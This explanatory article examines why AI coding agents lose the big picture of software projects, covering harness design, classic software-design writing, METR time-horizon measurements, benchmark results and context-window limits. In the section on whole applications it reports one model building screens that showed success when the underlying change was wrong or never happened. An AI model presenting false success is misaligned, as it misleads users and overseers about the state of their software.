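# Why AI systems still struggle to coordinate many small tasks while keeping the big picture of a software project

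## What it takes to keep a software project coherent

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, running commands and using the results to decide what to do next. Developers use these agents to fix bugs, write tests and add features. A software project of any size consists of many such tasks, and they depend on one another. A new feature has to work with the data that an older one stores, and adding it should not make the next change harder. A project is coherent as long as its parts follow one design and people can change one part without breaking the others.

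As of December 2026, agents program well. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that public models are rapidly getting better at the skills needed for AI research and development, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. Agents do less well at work that calls for judgment. METR also had models design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

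### How a coding agent works

The model only turns text into text. The program around it, called the harness, supplies its tools, instructions and memory and calls the model repeatedly. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a description of each available tool, the rules on which folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions from the developers and, last, the user's request. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run something, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a message and no tool call, and control then returns to the user.

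A request to fix a bug in the login code might take an agent through a dozen rounds of reading, editing and testing. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes an agent that reads several files, runs the existing tests to see which fail, edits the code, runs the tests again, fixes a problem found by a style checker and runs the tests once more. Tests are small programs that run a piece of the code and compare the result with the expected one. They catch many regressions, which are changes that break something that worked before. In most teams, the finished work then becomes a pull request, a proposed change to the shared codebase that somebody reviews before it goes in.

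Bolin explains that Codex keeps its requests stateless, so every call to the model includes the whole conversation so far: each message, each tool call, and the contents of each file the agent has opened. The prompt grows with every step, and one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each model has a context window, which limits how much text it can take into account at one time, and the model's own output counts towards that limit. When the text passes a set length, Codex replaces the earlier record with a shorter one and continues from there, a process called compaction.

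A design decision made last month can guide the agent today only if the text the agent is given states the decision or includes code that makes it clear.

Lynch (2026), in *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, uses "agent" to mean the harness alone and blames it for most of his troubles. He wanted to add passphrase-protected links to a small file-sharing app, a change of about 1,500 lines. OpenCode, the harness he used, split the feature into ten subtasks and worked through them one at a time, though he saw no reason why they could not run in parallel. Codex, running the model GPT-6 Astra, answered a request for a new feature with a plan he calls a "hodgepodge of low-level design decisions". He thinks a competent developer would have started with the changes to the screens and worked down, or with the data and worked up. The model writes the text of a plan, so a better harness may not fix that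 fault. These are one developer's experiences, but they illustrate the difference between dividing a job into pieces and knowing what the pieces are for.

### What the big picture consists of

Mastykarz (2026), in *"Coding is solved" misses the point*, gives the example of a request to add a button in a large, long-established organisation. Before writing any code, the developer must find out which service owns the function, whether it already has an interface, which patterns the architecture allows, what security rules apply, how the change will affect systems that depend on this one, and why nobody has built the button before. Very few of these questions are about writing code. They fall roughly into four groups: requirements, architecture, conventions and reasons.

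Requirements are what the program must do, for whom and within what limits. The person making the request states some of them and takes others for granted, such as that a button should not appear for customers who have not paid. Architecture is the division of a program into parts and the rules for how those parts depend on one another. An agent can work out much of the architecture, but not all of it, by reading the code. For example, if nine parts of a program reach the database through the same interface and a tenth bypasses it, the agent can seldom tell from the code alone whether the tenth is a mistake or a deliberate exception.

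Conventions are a team's habits, such as how it names things, how it reports errors, and which library it has stopped using. Teams can write these down, and Codex gathers such instructions from several places and adds them to the prompt. But people rarely write down a habit until a newcomer breaks it. The reasons for past decisions are the hardest to recover, because the file usually contains only the option the team chose. For example, a routine that looks slow may be there because a faster one failed on one customer's data three years ago.

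### A search tool in five stages

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents must keep extending their own code. In one small example, the agent has to build a command-line tool that searches source code, and it learns about each stage only when it reaches it.

1. The tool searches Python files, for an exact piece of text or for a regular expression, which is a formula for a pattern of characters.
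2. It also handles JavaScript and C++.
3. It finds structural patterns.
4. It gains finer rules for selecting matches, and it can repair what it finds.
5. It also handles Go, Rust and Java.

The task changes at the third stage, which uses structural patterns. A structural pattern describes the shape of code, regardless of its exact text. For example, a user might want every place where a program compares a value with itself, whatever the value is called and however the line is spaced. To find these places, the tool has to parse each file into a tree in which every expression sits under the statement that contains it. It then matches the pattern against the tree, using a placeholder that must stand for the same thing on both sides of the comparison.

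Suppose the agent wrote the first stage as a single function that picks out files ending in ".py", applies the regular expression to each line and prints the matches. The function is short and clear, and it does everything the first stage requires. The second stage only adds a few file endings and a branch or two. The third stage adds structural patterns, which can match code spanning several lines and require a separate parser for each language. The old function can only find text matches within a single line. The agent can replace it or, more quickly, add a second search next to it with its own file handling and printing. If it adds a second search, anyone who changes the output has to change it in two places, and the automatic repairs in stage four have to work with both searches.

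The first version could instead keep three tasks separate: recognising and reading a file in a given language, matching a rule against a file, and printing a match. This looks excessive for Python and plain text, but at the third stage the agent adds only a parser for each language and one new matcher, and the printing stays the same. The fifth stage needs only three more parsers. Orlanski and colleagues similarly contrast an agent that hard-codes one language's logic into the first version, and so faces cascading rewrites at the second and fifth stages, with one that avoids them by building an extensible parser interface.

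The single function would have been better for a customer who only ever wanted to search Python files. At stage one, the task doesn't specify whether the customer will ever want more than that.

### Where the design lives

The idea behind the second version of the search tool is more than fifty years old. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of dividing a small program into modules, parts that different people could write separately. The program makes an index of a text. It rotates each line so that every word in turn comes first, then prints all the rotated lines in alphabetical order. The first division follows the steps of the work, with one module each for reading, rotating, sorting and printing, and another to control the rest. In the second, each module hides a design decision from the others. For example, only the line-storage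 module depends on how the program stores its lines. Parnas then considered five decisions that might well change later.

| Decision that changes | Modules affected when modules follow the steps | Modules affected when modules hide decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | One | One |
| Keeping all lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into one machine word | Every module | Line storage |
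| Keeping an index of rotated lines instead of the lines themselves | Rotating, sorting, printing | Rotating |
| Sorting everything once, in advance | Sorting, printing | Sorting |

Both programs work. Parnas acknowledged that they could even be identical once assembled into running code, because the division matters only to the people who write, read and change a program. Similarly, the two search tools print the same matches and pass the same tests at stage one.

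Parnas advised starting from a list of the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and giving each one a module that hides it. For the search tool, that list would contain the language and the kind of pattern. Writing the list requires some idea of what people will want next, and Parnas's own attempt shows how easy it is to make mistakes even with a toy program. He later saw that his rotating module fixed the order of the rotated lines for no good reason, and he called this a design error. His argument also rests on a program that a good programmer could finish in a week or two, with no measurements of large ones. He judged the second division easier to understand, but said this judgment was subjective.

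Parnas left open who should draw up the list when hundreds of people work on one system. Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, had run into that problem at IBM, on the operating system OS/360. He held that the most important quality of a system's design is conceptual integrity: the whole should reflect one set of ideas, even at the price of leaving out good features that do not fit. Such a design, he wrote, has to come from "one mind, or from a very small number of agreeing resonant minds". (Brooks used "architecture" in a narrower sense than the usual one today, for the complete specification of what the user sees.)

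Brooks had learned this from experience on OS/360. Ten architects offered to write the specifications in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. The manager of 150 programmers offered to have his own people write them on time, with the architects coordinating, and pointed out that the 150 would otherwise sit idle. Brooks gave the job to the 150. They also finished three months late, the quality was much lower, and Brooks estimated that the lack of conceptual integrity added a year to debugging. That figure is one manager's guess about one project, and nobody could repeat the project with the architects writing the specifications to check it. Martin Fowler (2026), in *Mythical Man Month*, calls conceptual integrity perhaps the most enduring lesson he took from Brooks's book.

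Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, doubted that a design that begins in a few minds can be fully written down. In his view, the main product of programming is a theory of the program, held by the people who wrote it, and the code and documents are secondary. By a theory he meant the knowledge that lets a person explain how each part of the program relates to the outside world, justify why it is the way it is, and see how a new demand resembles something the program already does.

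His main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group B was able and highly motivated. It had the annotated code, full documentation and written design discussions, and could ask group A for advice. Yet in several major cases it ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Group A spotted these cases at once and offered simple solutions within the existing structure. Later, other programmers took over group B's compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

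Naur said that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the code still runs, and that reviving it from documents alone is "strictly impossible". An agent that opens an unfamiliar codebase is in group B's position, often with no group A to ask. The search tool is a stricter case. At each stage after the first, Orlanski and colleagues give the agent its earlier code without the conversation that produced it, so the agent starts with what Naur would call a dead program.

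Naur's conclusion rests on two cases he had seen or heard about, and on a philosophical view of knowledge that no set of rules can capture the relevant similarities. He was writing about people. A language model reads code far faster than a new colleague does, and experiments can test whether that reading gives it something that works like a theory. Naur also did not believe that careful design in advance would remove the difficulty. He pointed out that somebody has to design, test and describe any built-in flexibility, and that its usefulness depends entirely on future events.

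### The claim about human oversight

Many developers conclude from such difficulties that human oversight of software will remain necessary, however well agents come to write code. Human oversight means that people set the goals, check the results and can stop or correct the work. Ewerlöf (2026) supports this view in *Coding is NOT solved*, arguing that people cannot offload their understanding to AI and that understanding is the key to owning software. He makes exceptions for cases where nobody needs to read the code, such as proofs of concept and programs for personal use.

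The claim that people must oversee the work can rest on the fact that agents lose track of the whole project. It is then a prediction about agents, and better agents could prove it wrong. But if people must oversee the work because somebody has to answer for what the software does, the claim could hold even for an agent that never lost track of anything.

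## How success falls as tasks get longer

How fast agents' success falls as tasks get longer matters if the case for oversight rests on agents losing track of a project. The best-known measurements, from METR, show agents handling much longer tasks than they did a year ago. Agents repair many of their errors and tend to fail at the same things on each attempt, which weakens the usual explanation that success falls because small errors add up.

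### How METR measures a time horizon

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

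An agent then attempts every task, normally six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. The curve is logistic: it has the shape of a stretched S and falls from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of a task's length is an equal step along it. The formula can also be written without logarithms:

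P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and METR chooses h and b to fit each model's results. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number b sets how steeply success falls. The formula equals 0.8 when (t / h)^b is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b).

For example, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reports METR's figures for GPT-5, OpenAI's August 2025 model, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures put b at about 0.8, which means that each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a little under half. GPT-5 would then complete about 36% of tasks that take a person four and a half hours.

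In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models reach 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. They find that horizons double about every 3.6 months, roughly twice the pace METR first measured for 2019 to 2025. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is still the same as it was for GPT-5, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of about five hours.

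These figures describe how hard a task is, though people often mistake them for the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand workers could each do one. It wants long tasks like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. That makes the time horizon more relevant to whole projects than most coding scores are.

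### How far to trust the figures

The measurements are weakest for long tasks. When METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, 31 of them took eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of those 31. Estimates for the most capable models are therefore uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later labelled anything above 16 hours on that collection as unreliable. The 27-hour figure comes from newer tasks, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier estimates.

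Estimated time horizons also depend on choices in the analysis. Recent models' horizons fell by up to 20% when METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following noise too closely. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) identifies the main weakness as the human times, which METR treats as exact. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if stronger people worked on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

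A more basic problem, according to *How to game the METR plot*, is that a handful of tasks could change a model's score substantially. During 2025 the best models had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's data had only 14 tasks of that length. Many were security contests or machine-learning exercises, their topics were public, and AI companies were already training models on such work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks lasting two to four hours.

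The post also suggested that the logistic curve might produce the exponential trend by itself. A METR researcher, speaking personally, replied in the comments that other curves give exponential growth as well. Task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in score multiplies the horizon, and models' raw scores rise at a fairly steady rate. Another commenter pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% to GPT-5's 70%, yet its horizon was about twice as long. That doesn't necessarily mean Opus 4.5 was twice as good a programmer. The growth in horizons is well supported for tasks like METR's, but the horizon given for any one model is a rough estimate.

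METR acknowledges that its tasks, unlike a job, are self-contained, well specified and checkable by a program. The people it times have little or no background on each task, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Somebody who knew the codebase would need less time. METR is therefore comparing agents with other newcomers, and in Naur's terms neither has a theory of the program. In the original paper, agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work they scored substantially lower when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. METR's *Notes* report that maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing changes they reviewed.

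The tasks also end when the agent hands in its answer. Nobody has to add a feature to the result a month later, so a solution that is hard to change scores the same as one that is easy to change.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure how far such tasks are from daily work, using figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. He compares these with METR-style horizons for the same models, which he estimates from their scores on a general index of AI benchmarks. At 80% success, the internal horizons are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, and the estimated METR-style horizons are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The METR-style figures are extrapolations, while the internal ones come from company records, and some of the tasks staff gave the models may have been impossible, an objection Naam addresses. These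 problems would have to be very large to explain a gap of more than thirtyfold.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task consists of n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the whole. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is p multiplied by itself n times:

P(success) = p^n

To find the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, set p^n to 0.5 and take natural logarithms of both sides. This gives n × ln p = ln 0.5, and so:

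n = ln 0.5 / ln p

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. An improvement of 0.9 percentage points, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

People who depend on the software will want better than even odds, and the same formula works for any target.

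| Success rate for the whole task | Steps at p = 0.99 | Steps at p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69 | 693 |
| 80% | 22 | 223 |
| 90% | 10 | 105 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 |

The model so far assumes that errors are never repaired, but an agent that runs its tests and sees one fail can go back and fix the problem. Suppose the agent makes an error with probability e at each step and repairs a share r of these errors before they do any harm. The chance that a step leaves a lasting error is then e × (1 − r). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.9, this is 0.001. So an agent that gets 99% of its steps right and repairs nine errors in ten has the same 50% point, 693 steps, as one that gets 99.9% right and repairs nothing. The repairs take time and space in the context window, but they don't shorten the tasks the agent can finish.

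At a 27-hour horizon, an agent has even odds of finishing a task that takes a skilled person 27 hours. If that person takes one step that matters each minute, the task has 1,620 steps, and the agent can average only about one lasting error per 2,300 steps. An agent that slipped once in every hundred steps would have to repair about 96% of its slips. The step length is a guess, and METR's tasks may have far fewer steps where an error would ruin the result, but an agent with this horizon must make few slips, repair many of them, or both.

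*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows the same arithmetic in real codebases. Agents attempted 20 programming tasks that would each take an expert more than 1,000 minutes on average, in projects that averaged 104 files and over 15,000 lines. One set of tests checked the new requirements, and another checked for regressions. On average, more than 98% of the regression checks passed, but agents passed all of them on only 70–88% of tasks, so they broke something in up to three tasks out of ten.

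To pass a task, an agent had to pass every test in both sets. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, passing 16.7% of tasks. Feng and colleagues started with about 1,000 university assignments and real workflows, found that Codex already did most of the assignments well, and kept only a few that remained hard. This selection makes the score much lower than it would be for typical work of that length. The models also date from early 2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

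### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that something very like p^n explains METR's results. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take, however much it has already done. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate, and radioactive decay follows the same pattern. Each agent therefore has a half-life, which is its 50% time horizon, and it succeeds a quarter of the time on tasks twice that long. The hazard rate might be constant partly because a long task consists of many smaller ones, and failing any of them means failing the whole task.

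If the rate is constant, as Ord proposes, the 80% horizon must be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 of the 50% horizon, or about 32%. For GPT-5 that would be 44 minutes, but METR's figure was 25 minutes. The next table compares a constant rate with the logistic curve that passes through GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons.

| Length of task in human time | Success at a constant rate | Success on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
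| 17 minutes | 92% | 84% |
| 34 minutes | 84% | 76% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 25% | 36% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes | 6% | 24% |

GPT-5 does worse on short tasks than it would with a constant failure rate, and better on long ones. The lower rows depend on METR's choice of curve and on a small number of tasks, so the shortfall at 25 minutes is the stronger evidence.

Differences between tasks can produce this pattern. Suppose an agent completes 95% of one kind of one-hour task and 5% of another, and there are equal numbers of each, so it succeeds half the time overall. If the tasks are twice as long and the agent fails at a constant rate within each kind, it completes about 90% of the first kind and almost none of the second, or about 45% overall. A single constant rate for all tasks would have given 25%. Ord's rule could therefore be true of each task but not of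 the collection as a whole.

METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours look a lot like this example. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, six attempts at a task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time. Much of the apparent 50% chance of success comes from averaging tasks GPT-5 could do with tasks it couldn't.

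That limits what a developer can gain by trying again. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time, though somebody would still have to identify which attempt had worked. But with a third of the tasks out of reach, GPT-5 could not complete much more than two-thirds of them, however many attempts it made.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives more evidence against a constant failure rate. It estimates how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI from the results of 26 systems, without METR's assumption that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, even though an agent with the same chance of failing in every minute would have fifteen times as many chances to fail on the longer ones. Outside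 that range, difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes. So a model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern in *LongCLI-Bench*, where most runs stalled with less than 30% of the task complete. If the failure rate were constant throughout a task and 16.7% of runs succeeded, only about 42% would stop in the first 30% of the work. The comparison is loose because their score measures how much of the task was completed, not when the agent went wrong. But it suggests that many of these agents had trouble from the start, before small errors had much time to accumulate. Consistent with this, letting agents correct their work after seeing the test results helped only a little, while giving them a plan written by a person, or guidance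 along the way, helped considerably more.

Ord presented his proposal as a hypothesis and noted that it did not fit the people METR had tested. Their success fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. He suggested that people may be better at correcting steps that have gone wrong.

### What agents do after a mistake

The formula p^n also assumes that a mistake doesn't affect the rest of the work. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), using a simple task that needed no planning. The model received a dictionary that assigned a number to each word in a list. In each turn it got one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Even fairly small models began with almost perfect accuracy, but larger models kept the total right for many more turns.

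Accuracy fell as the turns went by, possibly because the text was getting longer or because it was filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier part of the record, keeping its length the same but changing how many of the model's past answers were wrong. Models did worse at the same turn when more of the earlier answers were wrong. The researchers call this self-conditioning. A language model continues the text it is given, so a record full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely. Making the models bigger did not eliminate the effect.

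If mistakes make further mistakes more likely, p falls as the work goes on, and success drops faster with length than p^n predicts. But in the same paper, models that write out their reasoning before they answer did not show this effect. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps of the task in a single turn. The leading coding models of late 2026 all reason this way, so the result gives little reason to expect simple self-conditioning in them. A running total is also an unusually harsh test, because every later total depends on the earlier ones and the model gets no signal, such as a failing software test, that it has gone wrong.

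Coding agents do get such signals and use them. In Vals AI's benchmark *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), agents build web applications from scratch. Vals AI's staff read the agents' records and found that most models at first got the commands for installing extra software wrong. The best models generally got them right on the second or third try, while the worst used up much of their time on failed attempts. Weaker models would also keep editing files until time ran out, leaving an application that did not run. In the formula's terms, these models differ in r, the share of errors they repair, at least as much as in how often they make errors.

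Agents also sometimes fail while repairing code because they overwrite a correct edit, or change it back and forth until it no longer works, a pattern known as coherence collapse. In 16,758 recorded attempts to fix real bugs, agents often failed after finding and editing the correct functions. Such cases made up 60–69% of capable models' failures with two common harnesses, and coherence collapse was the largest group among them. In five cases, the agent wrote the exact reference solution and later undid it. Keeping a saved copy of the earlier edit rescued all five.

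Five cases out of so many is a small number, but the true count could be higher, because a comparison with the reference solution would miss cases where an agent spoils a correct solution that differs from it. The records cover models up to about the GPT-5 generation, and later models may have less of this trouble. Still, a coding agent can reopen any file it has finished, so a longer run gives it more chances to damage earlier work. The formula p^n leaves out this risk because it treats a correct step as staying correct. Saving good versions limits the damage, but only if the agent or a test can recognise which version was good.

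### Whole applications

Agents that build complete applications do much better than the formula predicts for work with so many steps. *Vibe Code Bench* gives each agent a plain-language description of a web application, less than a page long, and up to five hours or 1,000 turns to build it. One description asks for a small social network in which people can post messages, follow one another, comment and search. As of 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 83.52%. Each application took it about 41 minutes and cost about $22.

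The score is an average over tests, and each application has between 20 and 60 tests. In each test, an automatic browser agent clicks through a task such as signing up and editing a profile, and the test counts as passed only if every step succeeds. Until November 2026, a test needed only 90% of its steps to succeed. When Vals AI regraded the same applications under the stricter rule, all the scores fell. A score of 83.52% therefore means that about one test in six had at least one failed step. No model consistently delivers applications that pass all their tests.

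These applications are new and small, and most of their features appear in thousands of others. *SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026) is more demanding. Across 12 tasks, agents had to build working copies of commercial products such as Shopify and Notion, starting from an empty folder and a detailed specification. The benchmark extends *SWE-Marathon*, a set of 20 long tasks that include reproducing software libraries, speeding up algorithms and cloning five products. Eight models each made three attempts at every product. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with an average of 74%, and the weakest model reached 27%. The models date from the summer of 2026, and several stronger ones have appeared since.

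The specification for each product made one core capability deliberately hard. The agents usually managed the parts that all such products share but had far more trouble with that capability.

| Product | Hard capability | Tests passed, best group | Tests passed, hard capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tableau | Charts that match the data query | 80% | 66% |
| Google Docs | Merging simultaneous edits | 84% | 60% |
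| Calendly | Scheduling across time zones | 84% | 33% |
| Shopify | Checkout without overselling | 72% | 8% |
| Notion | Rejecting invalid values | 75% | 2% |

The table somewhat exaggerates the contrast because Chauhan and colleagues compare the group of tests on which the agents did best with the one on which they did worst. The table also averages over all eight models, including the weak ones. Even so, an online shop that takes payments and lets customers log in but can sell its last item to two people is not close to finished.

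The individual failures are hard to explain as random slips. In 22 of 24 attempts at Shopify, two customers who checked out at the same moment could both buy the last item in stock. In 18 of 24 attempts at Calendly, the application offered appointments during the hour skipped when the clocks go forward. In 23 of 24 attempts at Notion, it accepted badly formed dates or invalid choices. If these errors had been random slips at one step in a thousand, different attempts would have failed in different places, but eight models from five companies repeatedly made the same omissions. Raising p on routine steps would do little to prevent them, as would another attempt by the same model. To avoid the Shopify error, for example, an agent has to think of two customers buying at once or run a test that makes it happen.

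Some of the errors did add up as the formula describes. In 17 of 24 attempts at the personnel software Rippling, small errors in how holiday entitlement grows with years of service made later results wrong when they depended on an employee's holiday balance.

Other failures occurred where parts that worked on their own had to work together. GPT-5.5's version of HubSpot, which keeps track of a company's customers and sales, passed about 85% of the checks on its inner workings. But a user could complete only about 14% of the required functions through its screens, because the agent had not connected the rest to anything a person could click. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to make the opposite mistake, building screens that showed success when the underlying change was wrong or had never happened.

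Chauhan and colleagues suspect that scores on tasks in existing codebases overstate how well agents can build a complete product. A mature codebase already has ways of handling time zones, duplicate records and errors, and an agent adding a feature can reuse them without noticing that someone had to choose them. An agent starting from an empty folder has to make those choices itself and follow them consistently throughout the program.

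## How agents keep or lose track of a project

An agent building a large program cannot keep all its earlier choices in view because the program does not fit into its context window. It works with whatever parts it gets from its searches, summaries and notes.

### How much of a project fits

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the average line of code has 35 characters, counting indentation, and a token covers three or four of them, a line takes about ten tokens and a project of a million lines takes about ten million. OpenAI's developer documentation, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input. A prompt containing only code could therefore hold about 92,000 lines, or 9% of the project. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a window of one million tokens for that model and 200,000 for the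 smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, whose window could hold about 2% of the project.

Ten tokens per line is a rough estimate. At seven tokens per line, GPT-6 Astra's context window would hold 13% of the project, and at fifteen it would hold 6%. *NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) excluded repositories of more than 120,000 lines because they exceed agents' context windows. If that limit assumes one-million-token windows, it implies about eight tokens per line.

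The agent also needs room for its instructions, the output of its tools and its own reasoning. A full window is expensive. At Claude Fable 5.1's prices, sending 900,000 tokens costs about $11 the first time, including caching, and about 23 cents for each later call that reuses them. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that one coding model took 154 turns per problem on average. With a full window, that many turns would cost about $46 per problem for the input alone.

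### Uneven use of long inputs

Models often do worse as their input grows, even when it fits within their limit, an effect researchers call context rot. The best models have nearly overcome it on tasks that only require finding something. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test that plants eight similar passages in a long conversation and asks for one of them. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of up to a million. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. In *GPT‑6 Astra*, Willison (2026) writes that OpenAI may have "vanquished" one of the continuing problems with long inputs.

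Keeping track of things that change is harder for a model than recalling something from the text. *LEAPS* (2026) tested models including Gemma-4 and Kimi-Linear on inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. As the inputs got longer, recall stayed fairly steady, but state tracking, which requires a model to follow changes through the text, declined. A coding agent uses recall to find the function that handles logins, but knowing what that function looks like after eleven edits is closer to state tracking.

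In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored best on nine of twelve kinds of task, but its performance still dropped drastically as the tasks got harder. Open models failed almost completely on most of the tasks. Models most often failed by running out of room for their answers. In their written reasoning, the open models sometimes found the right place, then expressed doubt and repeated the same line until they ran out of room.

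Where a passage appears in the input also affects how much a model uses it. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested three models on inputs of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and all three used evidence near the middle least.

Length may matter less than what the extra text contains. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, in five open models. At equal length, the models lost more accuracy when other text drew attention away from the evidence. The attention left on the evidence explained 35–58% of the variation in accuracy loss, while length explained 2–8%. These models had at most three billion parameters, far fewer than the leading coding models, so the result may not apply to those. If it does, codebases would pose a problem because they contain many near-duplicates, such as two functions with the same name or an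 old version that was never deleted.

An agent's own failed attempts can also distract it. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) tested GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 on long web searches. The models gave up or gave uncertain wrong answers long before their context windows were full, and did so more often as unsuccessful searches accumulated in the record. Telling them to continue helped little.

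### Searching and reading on demand

Most coding agents start out seeing very little of the project. In *LoCoBench-Agent* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the agent usually gets the project's introductory README file, a list of file names and the names of the files where the program starts. It has to find everything else with search tools. Agents that searched by meaning first and then read only a few files scored almost as high on the benchmark's measure of project understanding as agents that read widely.

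A search only finds what the agent thinks to look for. An agent asked to add a discount to an online shop will probably search for prices and discounts. It may never open the accounting code, which assumes that an invoice stays the same once the shop has sent it. Nothing in the search results shows that they left out a relevant file. Ding and colleagues found that weaker models got stuck in a loop of listing folders and reading files without changing anything, which used up their context.

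### What compaction leaves out

On a long task, the harness may have to compact the record of all this reading several times. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) points out that after each compaction, the shortened record is the only history available to the agent and to the next compaction. A detail that one summary omits is therefore missing from all later ones, unless the agent comes across it again. If each compaction kept a random 90% of the details, about 59% of the original details would be left after five compactions.

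*Slipstream* (2026) reports that harnesses usually compact well before the window is full to avoid context rot, but warns that details that seem incidental may be needed later. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* notes that compacting at fixed intervals can interrupt a subtask and erase information the model still needs, while waiting for the window to fill leaves the model working among stale text and old errors.

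*AutoCompact* (2026) trains the agent to decide when to compact its history and to write the summary itself. When the researchers ignored the trained model's requests to compact, it solved fewer tasks. *CliffCompaction* (2026) instead cuts long tool outputs by a fixed rule. At each compaction it also discards the previous shortened history, so that the agent does not act on partial information.

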